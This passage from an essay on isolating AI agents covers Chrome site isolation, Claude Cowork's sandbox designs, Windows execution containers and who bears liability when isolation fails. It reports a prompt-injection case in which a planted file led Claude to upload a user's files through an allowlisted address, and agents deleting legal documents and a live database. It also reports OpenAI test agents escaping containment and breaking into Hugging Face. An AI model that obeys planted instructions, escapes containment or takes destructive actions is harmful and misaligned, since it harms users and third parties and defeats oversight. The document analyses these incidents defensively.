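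- Host: the form of isolation, the exact container image, and whether the scorer and the answers were outside the agent's reach. An image's name isn't enough, because its publisher can later attach the same name to a different image. Docker also gives each image a fixed code, called a digest.
- Network: off, open, or limited to a list of sites, with the list.
- Resources: processors, guaranteed and maximum memory, the time limit, and how many sandboxes ran at once.
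- Failures: how many attempts ended because of the environment, and whether the testers counted, repeated or excluded them.

The report should also include the benchmark's version. Terminal-Bench now issues a new major version for any change to the agent's environment, including its memory, and treats earlier results as out of date until someone reruns them.

How testers count failures can change an agent's score. If an agent succeeds in 100 of 200 attempts and the environment stops another 20, its score is 50% when those 20 count as failures and 56% when they are excluded. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up software, sensibly excludes runs that an outside service interrupted but scores those in which the agent used too much memory. It also reports the processor model, the four or eight cores and 4 to 32 GiB of memory for each task, and the eight-hour limit.

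The accountant could meet most of these requirements in a short paragraph:

Each of the 120 attempts ran in its own Docker container with one processor, 2 GB of memory, no network and a 30-minute limit. The agents had a command line but no web search. The testers kept the correct totals and the scoring program outside the containers. A supplier's outage interrupted three attempts, which the testers repeated. Two agents ran out of memory, and the testers counted both as failures.

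With this information, a reader can tell that a low score doesn't reflect how the agents would perform with web access. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 percentage points unless the testers have documented and matched the settings.

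## Isolation built and run by the platform

Nearly everyone who uses a computer depends on a sandbox, but few have ever configured one. Opening a web page runs code that a stranger wrote, and the browser isolates that code without asking the user anything. Some developers of agents and operating systems are now trying to do the same for agents.

### How Chrome isolates web pages

Google has built Chrome as separate programs since the browser launched in 2008. The main one, the browser process, has the user's normal access to files and the network. Others, called renderers, run the code in web pages and draw the result on the screen. The operating system confines each renderer. On Linux, it does this with the same namespaces and seccomp filters that bubblewrap can use. A renderer can't open the user's files or connect to the network directly, so it has to send a request to the browser process,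 which can deny it. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the drawing code therefore needs a second flaw to get at the user's documents.

This protected the computer from web pages, but it protected websites less well from each other. Chrome sometimes used the same renderer for several sites, so a malicious page that took control of it might read email open in another tab. Site isolation gives each site its own renderers, even when one site's content appears inside another's page. The work became urgent in January 2018, when researchers disclosed Spectre, a processor flaw that could let code read memory in its own program that it should not have been able to access. A page could use Spectre without a bug in Chrome.

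By July 2018 Google had turned on site isolation for 99% of Chrome's desktop users. It said the additional renderer processes increased Chrome's total memory use by about 10–13%. For a browser using 2 GB, that is 200 to 260 MB, slightly more than an idle Claude Code session uses. Phones had less memory to spare, so in 2019 Google limited the Android version to sites where people enter passwords. Google made the tradeoff between memory and security itself, so people who had never heard of Spectre got the protection without having to make a decision.

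A browser can have one strict policy for everybody because most pages work without the user's files. When a site needs a file, such as a CV for a job application, the browser opens the usual window for choosing one. To the user this is just attaching a CV, but choosing the file also gives the page permission to read that file and no others.

Agents are harder to isolate this way because much of their value comes from combining things that a browser keeps apart. For example, an agent that checks a contract against an email thread has to read both. No single policy could suit every task.

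### Claude Cowork's three designs

Anthropic has tried three ways of isolating Claude Cowork. It didn't expect Cowork's users to judge shell commands, so it concluded that they needed a boundary that is always on and has no exceptions.

The first version ran the whole agent in a VM on the user's computer. The VM had its own Linux system and could access only two folders on the real disk, the one the user had chosen and Claude's settings folder. Saved passwords and keys stayed outside the VM. Because the agent's main loop also ran in the VM, no program outside it had the authority to let a command escape. Claude Code does have such a program, which decides whether each command runs in the sandbox. A hidden instruction or a tired user's click can lead that program to run a command outside the sandbox.

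This version was unusable if the VM failed to start, so Anthropic moved the main loop out of the VM and left only code execution inside. It also moved out the local connectors, or MCP servers, because they were hard to inspect in the VM, broke when it was updated, and sometimes needed a database on the host. Anthropic now treats them like any other software that a user chooses to install.

Anthropic says that moving the main loop had little effect on security, since the VM still confined the code that Claude ran. The VM does confine that code, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, local sessions also read and write files, fetch web pages and run local connectors directly on the computer. Permission checks in Anthropic's own software now provide protection that the hypervisor used to provide. Anthropic warns that the parts a company builds itself are usually the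 weakest, and says that in its products the hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor have held up while custom parts have failed.

Such a check can mishandle a symbolic link, a kind of shortcut. A link in a permitted folder can lead to a forbidden one, so the software has to follow the link before deciding whether to allow access. If it decides first, the agent can reach the forbidden folder through the link.

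The local VM could also cause problems that users had little hope of solving. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* describes a Windows error, "EXDEV: cross-device link not permitted", that can appear because the user has set Windows to save new content on a second drive. Users don't have to write a sandbox policy, but to fix this error they have to change that setting, then uninstall and reinstall Cowork.

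In 2026 Anthropic moved both the main loop and code execution to its own servers by default. The change launched in beta, starting with Max plan subscribers, according to TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web*. The design resembles the temporary containers that Anthropic already used to run code on claude.ai. Its engineers designed those containers more to protect the company's systems, and customers from one another, than to protect users' computers.

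Each Cowork session in the cloud has its own sandbox, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. All traffic leaves through a proxy outside the sandbox, where the agent can't alter it. The sandbox can't reach private network addresses, so a compromised agent can't use it to get into an employer's internal systems. The sandbox holds only temporary credentials, and the credentials for a user's connected accounts never enter it.

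| Design | Where the main loop runs | Where commands run | What it gained | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in a local VM | In the VM | In the VM | No program outside could grant an exception | Nothing worked if the VM failed to start |
| Only commands in a local VM | On the user's computer | In the VM | Claude could respond and help when the VM failed | File tools and local connectors depended on software checks |
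| Cloud session | On Anthropic's servers | On Anthropic's servers | No local VM to repair, and work continues when the laptop is closed | Files go to Anthropic, and many users can't choose to run new tasks locally |

The cloud agent can still work on local files, but each request goes through the Claude Desktop app, which allows access only to folders the user has connected. According to Anthropic's help pages, the app has to be open, and the user has to have started the session on the desktop or scheduled it in advance. Code that goes wrong in the sandbox can't delete the laptop's home folder, but Claude can still damage files in a connected folder, for example by overwriting a contract.

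Under Anthropic's October 2026 rules, people on the Pro and Max plans can run local sessions only for tasks they started on their computers before 6 October. The company is also gradually combining chat and Cowork into one product, which has no option to run tasks locally. Administrators of company accounts can turn off cloud sessions and keep Cowork on employees' computers. A freelance lawyer may have the same duties of confidentiality as a large firm but has less choice about where an agent handles a client's files.

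### Isolation built into Windows

OpenAI had to assemble its own sandbox for Codex because Windows had nothing suitable. In June 2026 Microsoft announced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a system that any agent's developer can use. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) explains that developers specify what an agent may reach, and MXC enforces those limits with the operating system's isolation features. Despite the name, not all of these features are containers in the usual sense.

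Process isolation confines a single program and suits quick jobs, such as running a script the agent has just written. Session isolation gives the agent its own Windows account and separates it from the user's desktop, clipboard, keyboard and mouse. This matters when an agent works for hours alongside its user. An agent that shared the user's session might read a password the user had just copied, or type into the wrong window. A separate account also makes it easier to tell later whether the agent or the person changed a file.

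Microsoft said the first release would support only sessions without an interactive desktop, so it would not have suited an agent that has to click through an accounting program. Microsoft also planned small VMs for agents that handle sensitive data or run untrusted code.

Microsoft made MXC generally available on Windows 11 on 7 October. *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported that VMs were still a future option at that point. During the preview, Microsoft had warned that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries", a warning quoted in the security company Origin's analysis of the code. General availability means that Microsoft considers MXC ready for ordinary use, but it isn't evidence of how well MXC resists a determined attacker. Origin's analysis doesn't provide that evidence either, because it covered only how Microsoft had built MXC.

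Developers and IT administrators write the policy, according to *Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft's October announcement. The agent can't control the policy, so it can't give itself more access. In Microsoft's example, an agent updating a website may change the site's files and read the server's settings, but it can't change those settings, even if it decides that would be the quickest way to finish.

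Ordinary users get this protection only for agents whose developers have adopted MXC. In October, these included Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw, while support for Claude Code was still to come. An agent can also support a sandbox but leave it off by default, as GitHub's Copilot app and OpenClaw did shortly before the October release.

MXC lets agents explain that a task failed because they lacked permission, then request access or try a safer method. This may help newcomers more than stronger isolation would. A user would no longer have to work out that "Is the docker daemon running?" means a sandbox blocked something. The benefit depends on each agent's developer using the feature.

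Employers are getting more control over the agents on company computers. In November, Microsoft's device-management service, Intune, gained a preview feature that finds these agents (Burgerhout 2026, *Microsoft Ignite 2026*). If it finds an unapproved agent, it can cut that computer off from company data. Approved agents run under Intune's policies and MXC. Employees don't have to configure anything, but some who lose a useful agent will probably move the work to a personal laptop, which the company doesn't control.

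Microsoft also offers isolation away from the user's computer. With Windows 365 for Agents, an agent works on a Windows PC in Microsoft's cloud, and that PC can be discarded if something goes wrong. The product is for organisations, and the *Windows 365 for Agents documentation* starts with steps for an administrator to set up billing and a policy for creating the PCs.

Apple and Google have taken more limited steps. In June 2025 Apple released an open-source tool that runs each Linux container on a Mac in its own small VM. The isolation is strong, but people use the tool from the command line. Apple also supplies the virtualisation software behind Cowork's local VM on the Mac, though Anthropic had to build the rest.

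In December 2025 Google described a way to extend site isolation to an agent that operates Chrome. The browser would limit the agent to sites relevant to its task, and on some of them the agent could read but not click or type. The user would have to confirm sensitive steps such as purchases. If an agent were comparing flights, a malicious travel page could not send it to the user's mailbox unless the browser had classified the mailbox as relevant. This is close to what people who don't write policies need, but it covers only what the agent does in the browser.

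### What it costs to rely on a platform

With a local sandbox, the model's supplier still receives whatever the model reads, but with a cloud sandbox it can receive much more. If an accountant wants the total of 300 payslips, a script in a local VM could add them up so that only the total has to reach the model. In a cloud session, the payslips themselves go to Anthropic's servers.

Anthropic doesn't train Claude on the data of its Team and Enterprise customers, and it says it removes deleted tasks from its storage within 30 days. Many businesses will find that acceptable, but a doctor or lawyer may need permission from a patient or client before sending the files, and deleting the task later doesn't replace that permission.

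Isolation also makes it harder for companies to see what the agent is doing. Many use endpoint detection and response software, which monitors employees' computers for signs of an attack. This software detects Cowork's local VM as a single program and can't inspect the activity inside it. Cloud sessions don't run on the employee's computer, so the software can't monitor them either. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve records of what happened, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. If an agent copies client files, the security team may find out only afterward, from a log.

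Agents may be easier to monitor when the operating system isolates them. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* lists the company's security tools among the sources of information about an agent's activity. But agents are probably easiest to monitor under the weaker forms of isolation, so a company may have to choose between stronger isolation and better monitoring.

Cloud sessions need an internet connection throughout. A local agent that relies on a model in the cloud also stops when the connection drops, but its half-finished spreadsheet may already be on the user's laptop. Anthropic doesn't keep a cloud session's working files after the session ends unless Claude has delivered them, so a user with a deadline would do well to ask for drafts along the way.

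Dependence on one supplier is harder to reduce. People who chose Cowork because it ran on their own computers found that Anthropic could change that. Their sessions, scheduled tasks and stored instructions are in a Claude account, so they would have to set up their work again if they left. MXC creates less of this dependence because it is open source, works with agents from several companies, and also runs on macOS and Linux.

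A supplier's mistake can also affect all its users at once. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, people reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run code before the user had answered "Do you trust this folder?", so even a user about to answer no could have been attacked. Anthropic fixed the flaws by waiting for the answer before reading the project's settings. Users could not reasonably have found or fixed the flaws, which matters for liability as well as design. But one fix protected everyone who updated, which is the main advantage of having an expert supplier run the isolation.

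### A leak through an approved address

The allowlist for Cowork's local VM included Anthropic's own service, because the agent has to contact it to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could exploit this. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the allowlist.

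Every part of the VM worked. The mistake was to treat the allowlist as a list of safe places, because allowing a place allows everything that anyone can do there. Permission to contact Anthropic's service so that the model could respond was also permission to upload files to any customer's account.

The same applies to github.com and other popular addresses. A user asked whether to allow a familiar web address is likely to judge it by the company's reputation, which is the wrong test because an attacker can open an account with a reputable company.

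Anthropic added a second proxy that inspects requests to its service and rejects any that don't carry the session's own credential. This was possible because Anthropic knew exactly what a legitimate request looked like. It can't do the same for every website, and neither can an office worker. Platforms could at least review the addresses they approve by default and offer narrower permissions, such as downloading from a site without uploading to it.

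### What the user still has to decide

Even with a perfect platform, the user would have to judge which files are confidential, whose messages the agent should read, and whether the finished work is right. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* similarly says that Cowork's cloud sandbox protects the user's computer but doesn't change what Claude can do with the access the user has granted.

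The user first decides which folders to share. Sharing a folder that contains only what the task needs is much safer than sharing the whole Documents folder to make sure the agent never lacks anything. The user also has to consider the type of access. Anthropic's engineers describe three types for Cowork: reading only, reading and writing, and reading and writing without deleting. The third should have prevented the loss of the 110 legal documents that Cowork deleted, though it would not stop an agent from overwriting a good document with a bad one.

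Connected accounts can be riskier than folders, because actions there affect other people and are often impossible to undo. A connector that runs on somebody else's server may also change what it does after the user approves it, and the original approval will still apply. Anthropic suggests trying unfamiliar connectors with invented data first.

Cowork's current controls for connected accounts are hard to follow. The established version has three modes, Manual, Auto and Skip, and each tool in a connected account also has its own setting. A tool set to "Needs approval" prompts the user in Manual mode. In Auto mode it usually runs without a prompt unless an automated check finds the action risky, and in Skip mode it runs without one. Anthropic is adding an "Always ask" setting that should prompt the user in every mode, but Claude may still be able to get the same information through another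 tool without asking.

The user's final decision is whether to accept the results. A sandbox can't detect a wrong total that looks plausible. Cowork prompts the user before permanently deleting a file, which helps with one kind of damage, but the user still has to check the files Claude changed.

An interface could ask about all of this in terms people already use. If a teacher wants an agent to renumber some lecture notes and email them to a colleague, for example, the screens might read as follows.

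| When | What the screen says | What the teacher can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | "The agent can open and change the 34 files in Lecture Notes. It can't see your other files. We've saved a copy of the folder." | Use this folder, pick a smaller one, or let the agent read but not change it |
| Before the task | "To do this, the agent needs to write one email to Dr Shah. It doesn't need to read your inbox." | Show me the email before it goes, or don't use my email |
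| During the task | "The agent wants to open Exam Answers, which isn't in the folder you chose." | Allow this file for this task, or carry on without it |
| After the task | "31 files changed, 3 unchanged, none deleted. Page numbers changed in all 31. In Week 6, a paragraph is also missing." | Look at Week 6, keep the changes, or put everything back |

The platform would turn the answers into technical rules. Choosing a folder would attach only that folder to the sandbox, much as choosing a CV to upload in a browser gives the web page only that file. Permission to send one email to one person would require a narrow credential, because ordinary mailbox access often covers far more. The platform would have to keep the saved copy where the agent couldn't reach it.

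The screens should also help the user correct a poor choice. If the teacher picked the whole Documents folder, the platform could show that it contains 12,000 files, including tax returns, and suggest the folder with the notes. The platform should use ordinary software to count the files and compare the versions, not rely on the agent's summary.

Nobody has tested these screens. They may work better than approval prompts, since a missing paragraph is easier to judge than a shell command. But a hurried teacher could still keep the changes without opening Week 6. The platform should keep the saved copy for several weeks, so the teacher can restore the paragraph after noticing in class that it is missing.

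## Who should be responsible when isolation fails

Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* says users "remain responsible for all actions taken by Claude" on their behalf. That includes messages, purchases, changed files and the work of scheduled tasks. These tasks run in the cloud even when the user's computer is off, so a user can be responsible for something that happened while they were asleep, in a sandbox they didn't build and can't inspect.

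Responsibility for isolation can mean building it, keeping it working, or bearing the loss if it fails. Somebody has to do each of these, but one party needn't do all three. For example, a car maker designs the brakes, the owner has them serviced, and an insurer may pay after a crash.

Responsibility for building the isolation is the easiest to assign, because few users could build it themselves. Responsibility for maintaining it is more divided, because the supplier has to find and fix flaws, but the user or an employer's IT staff may decide when to install the fix. Most of the disagreement is about who should pay when isolation fails.

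### The case for platforms

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. One way is to make the party that can prevent an accident most cheaply, which lawyers call the least-cost avoider, pay for the harm. That party then has a reason to prevent any accident that costs less to prevent than to compensate.

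Suppose a supplier has a million users, and each year one in a thousand of them loses files worth $5,000. The losses total $5 million. If every user spent an hour a year on backups, with that hour valued at $30, the backups would cost $30 million a year. The supplier could instead save a copy of each folder before its agent changed anything. If that cost $2 million a year and prevented four-fifths of the losses, it would reduce them by $4 million.

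Without liability, perhaps nobody would act to prevent these losses. Each user's expected loss is $5 a year, so by Herley's reasoning about effort and harm, a sensible user would skip a $30 precaution. The supplier also has little reason to spend $2 million preventing other people's losses unless customers leave. If it had to pay for those losses, adding the copies would reduce its yearly cost from $5 million to $3 million.

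The figures are invented, but the supplier does have a real advantage because it can build the feature once, while users would each have to do the work themselves. It can also fix a fault once for everyone, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's folder-trust flaws.

Suppliers also know more about the risks because they can study failures across many sessions, while most users see only their own. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed asking which party can best compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and act on the answer. Someone who has used an agent for a month can't estimate how often it deletes the wrong folder or redesign the harness to prevent it.

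Calabresi also thought that spreading a loss over many people could reduce the harm. In the example, if the supplier pays for the losses and raises its price to cover them, each user pays $5. Otherwise each victim loses $5,000, which may be enough to close a small business.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, makes a similar argument in a model bill for US states. The bill would treat the developer of a frontier model (one of the most advanced models) as its manufacturer, partly because the developer can test the model and prevent foreseeable harm. For isolation, though, the least-cost avoider is often whoever makes the harness. In the 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the harness contributed to more cases than the model or the user. The distinction hardly matters to customers when one company supplies both the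 model and the harness, but many harnesses run models from other companies.

### Asking users to watch for attacks

When Anthropic launched Cowork in January 2026, it advised users to monitor Claude for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, Willison (2026) objected that it was unfair to ask non-programmers to do this.

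The objection is strong because an attack can look like ordinary work. The leak through Anthropic's service involved only shared files and an approved address, so even an engineer might not have noticed anything wrong.

Willison repeated the point in *Cowork*, a Hacker News discussion started by adocomplete. Another commenter compared the advice to telling people not to click on suspicious links, and expected it to be just as effective. A third mentioned passkeys, which replace passwords and work only on the genuine website, so users don't have to recognise a fake login page.

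One commenter defended the advice by arguing that Cowork was available only to Max subscribers, who paid at least $100 a month and were probably at least semi-technical. That defence no longer applied four days later, on 16 January, when Anthropic opened Cowork to people on its $20 plan. Cowork is now available on every paid plan.

Anthropic kept the sentence about suspicious actions in its February advice, *Using Cowork safely*, and it was still there in November. Anthropic now also tells users that they shouldn't expect to check every command, and that they should watch for files or websites they didn't mention and for tasks that grow beyond what they asked for.

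This is an improvement, because a teacher can compare what Claude is doing with what they asked for without knowing how prompt injection works. But it still depends on somebody watching. Anthropic warns that Claude could act on hidden instructions before the user notices, and that nobody can monitor a scheduled task in real time. It therefore advises against scheduling tasks that involve sensitive files or actions that are hard to undo. Watching can sometimes limit the damage, but the system still needs to be built so that the attack fails.

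### The limits of a platform's duty

Under Calabresi's argument, users also bear some responsibility, because they can prevent some losses more easily than the platform can. For example, the platform can't tell that an ordinary-looking folder contains papers from a client's divorce, but the lawyer sharing it knows this and can pick another folder in a few seconds.

Suppliers can still make a user's choice more or less dangerous, so a supplier that makes access easy to grant and hard to take back shares responsibility for the result. Wang and colleagues found that 16 of the 21 agent systems they reviewed let users set an agent's boundaries, but that clicking "always allow" widens those boundaries and no system has a principled way of narrowing them again. When an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025, they attributed the loss to a sandbox that was too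 broad, because it gave the agent write access to the live system during development work.

A user who overrides a warning has a weaker claim, but how much weaker depends on how clearly the warning explained the risk. Someone who clicks past "This will permanently delete 212 client files" has accepted a known risk, while someone who clicks "allow" under a 300-character script usually doesn't know what they have accepted.

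Open-source software is a harder problem because there may be nobody who can compensate users. OpenClaw's volunteers can improve its defaults, but they may not have the money to cover users' losses, and the threat of a lawsuit could persuade them to stop publishing their work. A company that sells a product containing free software can be legally responsible for the whole product, but someone who downloads the software directly has no such company to turn to. They could perhaps make a claim against the model's supplier, but that supplier didn't build the sandbox and can't repair it. Insurance might cover some of these losses. Otherwise I see no good answer, and safe defaults matter more because compensation is unlikely.

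Strict duties might also remove useful functions. Willison pointed out in the discussion adocomplete started that the surest way to prevent data theft is to stop the agent from sending data out, and that this has "huge implications on usability and capabilities". Even downloading a file can leak a secret if the agent puts the secret in the web address. A supplier that had to pay for every leak might block internet access, and a user who wanted to look up a train time would go elsewhere. A narrower duty would avoid much of this by requiring the supplier to provide a safe default and a clear way to opt out. The supplier would be more likely to have to pay for losses under the default than for losses after the user made an informed choice to opt out.

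Large companies can meet such duties more easily, because the cost of legal advice, testing and insurance doesn't shrink in proportion to a company's sales. Shared components reduce the disadvantage for small developers, who can use the isolation built into Windows instead of creating their own. A large model supplier can increase the disadvantage if its contracts require smaller business customers to cover any claims against the supplier. The Future of Life Institute proposes making such contracts void when they shift a frontier developer's liability onto another business.

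The last objection is that people take less care when somebody else will pay. If a supplier replaced the full value of every lost file, some users would stop keeping backups, and everyone's subscription would go up. The law usually deals with this by reducing compensation when the victim was also at fault, so a user who loses $4,000 and is found 25% responsible by a court recovers $3,000. Full compensation is rare anyway. No payment restores a year of lecture notes, and making a claim takes time, so most people would still have good reasons to avoid the loss.

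### One lost folder

Suppose a self-employed bookkeeper connects a folder called Invoices 2026 to an agent and asks it to remove duplicates. The sandbox blocks one of the agent's commands. The harness offers to rerun it outside the sandbox, and the bookkeeper clicks "allow". The command deletes everything in that folder and in Invoices 2025, which the bookkeeper never connected, and there is no backup.

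The supplier can argue that the bookkeeper chose the folder, gave permission to change it and approved the command. The bookkeeper can reply that they approved the removal of duplicates, and that the prompt displayed a script they couldn't read. The supplier's argument is stronger for Invoices 2026, because the sandbox allowed changes to that folder and a command inside it could have deleted the same files. The bookkeeper's argument is stronger for Invoices 2025, which only the fallback exposed. Responsibility for that loss depends mostly on what the bookkeeper understood when they approved the command.

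| Circumstances | Cheapest way to prevent the loss | Who should bear most of it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the connected folder, and the harness kept no copy | The supplier saves a copy before the task | The supplier |
| The agent deletes the other folder after a prompt that showed only a script | The supplier limits the rerun to the files it needs, or names the folders at risk | The supplier |
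| The agent deletes the other folder after a prompt that named it and offered a safer option | The bookkeeper chooses the safer option | The bookkeeper |
| The bookkeeper had turned off saved copies after a clear warning | The bookkeeper leaves them on | The bookkeeper |
| The supplier had fixed the fault, but the bookkeeper postponed the update for months | The supplier installs updates automatically, or the bookkeeper accepts them | Both |

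The right-hand column follows from the least-cost argument and is not a prediction of what a court would decide. It makes the supplier pay for some mistakes by a model that nobody knows how to make perfect, which seems fair where a saved copy would have made those mistakes harmless.

### European law

The European Union has separate laws on building secure products and on paying for harm. Its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers must supply products with secure default settings, fix security flaws for a support period that is normally at least five years, and protect users' data against changes the user hasn't authorised. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, but the duty to report flaws that attackers are exploiting applies from 11 September 2026.

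The Act doesn't mention agents' sandboxes. A regulator could argue that a harness that gives an agent the user's full access by default isn't secure by default. The manufacturer could reply that the Act bases its requirements on an assessment of the product's risks, and that approval prompts or a reviewing model deal with those risks. Regulators may have a stronger case over prompt injection, which is plainly a security problem, than over an agent's own mistakes. In the bookkeeper's case, they would also have to decide whether clicking "allow" authorised the deletion.

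A company that breaks the Act's main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but none of the fine goes to the bookkeeper.

The new Product Liability Directive governs compensation. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It explicitly counts software as a product, which was disputed under the 1985 rules. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and, in technically complex cases, can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage. These powers would help someone who doesn't know why an agent ran a particular command.

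Under the liability law, the court presumes that a product was defective if it broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. Once the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties apply, an insecure default could therefore help a victim win compensation.

The new directive still wouldn't help the bookkeeper, because it covers the destruction of data only if the owner doesn't use it for professional purposes, and invoices are work files. A teacher's lecture notes would be excluded for the same reason. Someone who lost a family archive could claim, but would have to show a financial loss or rely on national rules about other kinds of harm. If they could restore the archive from a backup at no cost, they might have no loss to claim for. Since the directive excludes most of what office workers give to agents, those workers have to depend on contract law and ordinary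 negligence.

Both laws exempt free and open-source software that its developers supply outside commercial activity. Publishing the source code isn't enough to qualify. OpenAI, for example, publishes the code of Codex's command-line tool but supplies the tool as part of a business. Volunteers who give away a harness and make no money from it would normally be exempt. A company that builds their software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in that software as well as in its own. The Cyber Resilience Act also creates a category, with lighter duties and no fines, for organisations such as foundations that support open-source projects intended for commercial use.

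### Official guidance and American bills

In 2026 six government authorities, including Australia's cyber security centre and two US agencies, CISA and the NSA, published joint guidance on agents. Zheng and colleagues report that it urged organisations to adopt agents carefully and described ways to secure them. The guidance also recommended using agents for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It isn't binding, but a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care could use it as evidence of what careful organisations were doing at the time. It could also count against a business that gave an agent unrestricted access to its client records.

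The United States has no federal law written for these losses, though members of Congress have proposed several. In December 2026 three House members released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The draft has one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

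The clause refers to "third parties." If an agent sends a client's tax return to a stranger, the client is probably a third party, but the bookkeeper who was using the agent probably isn't, so the clause may not cover the lost invoices. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan proposed in October, would also make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. It makes sense to start with third parties because they never agreed to any terms and had no settings to change, but users who suffer the damage themselves need a different rule.

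The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill from 2025, comes closer. It would apply product liability law to AI systems, so that injured people and state attorneys general could sue developers over a defective design or a failure to warn, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*, by the lawyer Stone, explains that organisations that deploy an AI system could also be liable if they misused it or modified it without permission, but could ask to leave the case if the developer was available and solvent. This would partly address the open-source problem by giving the victim somebody to sue when the developer has no money, but it would not help hobbyists who install the software themselves.

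The Future of Life Institute offers states two bills. The first, on product liability, would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers liable together, then divide the cost according to how much each contributed. Courts would decide whether a model was defective by looking at human control, security measures and testing before release. The second, on strict liability, would ban liability waivers and forced arbitration and give victims six years to sue after discovering an injury. That deadline would matter most for leaks, because someone whose files an agent copied to a stranger may not find out for years.

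### What terms of service assign to users

For now, many disputes between a user and a supplier start with the contract. Anthropic holds users responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, even in computer use, where Claude clicks and types directly in the user's own apps. Anthropic says this mode has no sandbox and isn't covered by Cowork's protection against permanent deletion. Users therefore have the most responsibility when they are least protected by isolation, though Anthropic explains this clearly and advises people to start with low-stakes tasks.

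Suppliers also limit what they will pay. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 capped its liability at $100 or the amount the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Anthropic's consumer terms of late 2025 had the same minimum but counted only six months of payments. For somebody paying $20 a month, the cap was $240 at OpenAI and $120 at Anthropic. Neither would cover a day of the bookkeeper's work. OpenClaw, which is free, excludes liability altogether in its open-source licence.

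An organisation that provides an agent may pass the same responsibility on to its users. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* tells people at the university that they are responsible for anything Claude does for them, including messages and purchases. These users may have had little influence over which agent the university chose, which is a reason not to make them pay under Calabresi's argument.

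However, a contract between a supplier and a user can't take away the rights of a stranger whose data the agent leaked. The EU directive also prevents manufacturers from excluding liability for the damage it covers, so a $120 cap wouldn't apply to a European's family archive. The cap could still apply to the invoices if national law allows.

### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. This is the clearest kind of case for holding a platform responsible, because OpenAI had built the models, run the test and chosen the isolation, and no ordinary user had picked a folder or clicked "allow".

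The suit alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices, and that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights a community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to change the company's practices, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. The total would depend on what the court counted as a violation. Together, the two entities would owe $400,000 for 80 violations or $5 billion for a million.

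In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) made an argument resembling Calabresi's, objecting to making the public pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. Hugging Face could improve its own defences, but it had no control over how securely OpenAI ran its tests.

OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. A spokesperson said the company had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, including independent ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If all the laboratories do share the problem, that is a reason for rules that apply to all of them, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate. The court hasn't yet decided whether they were.

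Part of the dispute is about what OpenAI disclosed. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state also accuses the company of answering its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). In August, a coalition of 15 states had already demanded more openness from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*).

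This matters for the least-cost argument, which assumes that suppliers know best how their isolation fails. If they keep that knowledge to themselves, regulators can't tell whether suppliers are using it, and insurers can't set sensible premiums. A duty to report failures may therefore be as important as a duty to pay for them. But even if California wins completely, the case won't decide who pays for the bookkeeper's invoices, because it concerns OpenAI's own testing and public statements.

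### Regulating what the user sees

Regulators could also set rules for an agent's interface, much as they already require marketing emails to include an easy way to unsubscribe. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 agent systems and identifies six features that regulators might require, including a visible record of the agent's actions, a way to interrupt the agent or take over from it, and memory that the user can inspect and edit.

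Feng and colleagues' most unusual proposal is to show users the health of the sandbox, including its age and any evidence that the agent's activity has leaked out. Many systems show that an agent is working in a sandbox, but few show whether the sandbox still contains the agent. They would regulate this display before the other features, because companies already have commercial reasons to make agents easy to follow and interrupt, but much less reason to advertise a weak sandbox. A company would also have to find a way to measure sandbox health before displaying it, so the rule might improve the isolation.

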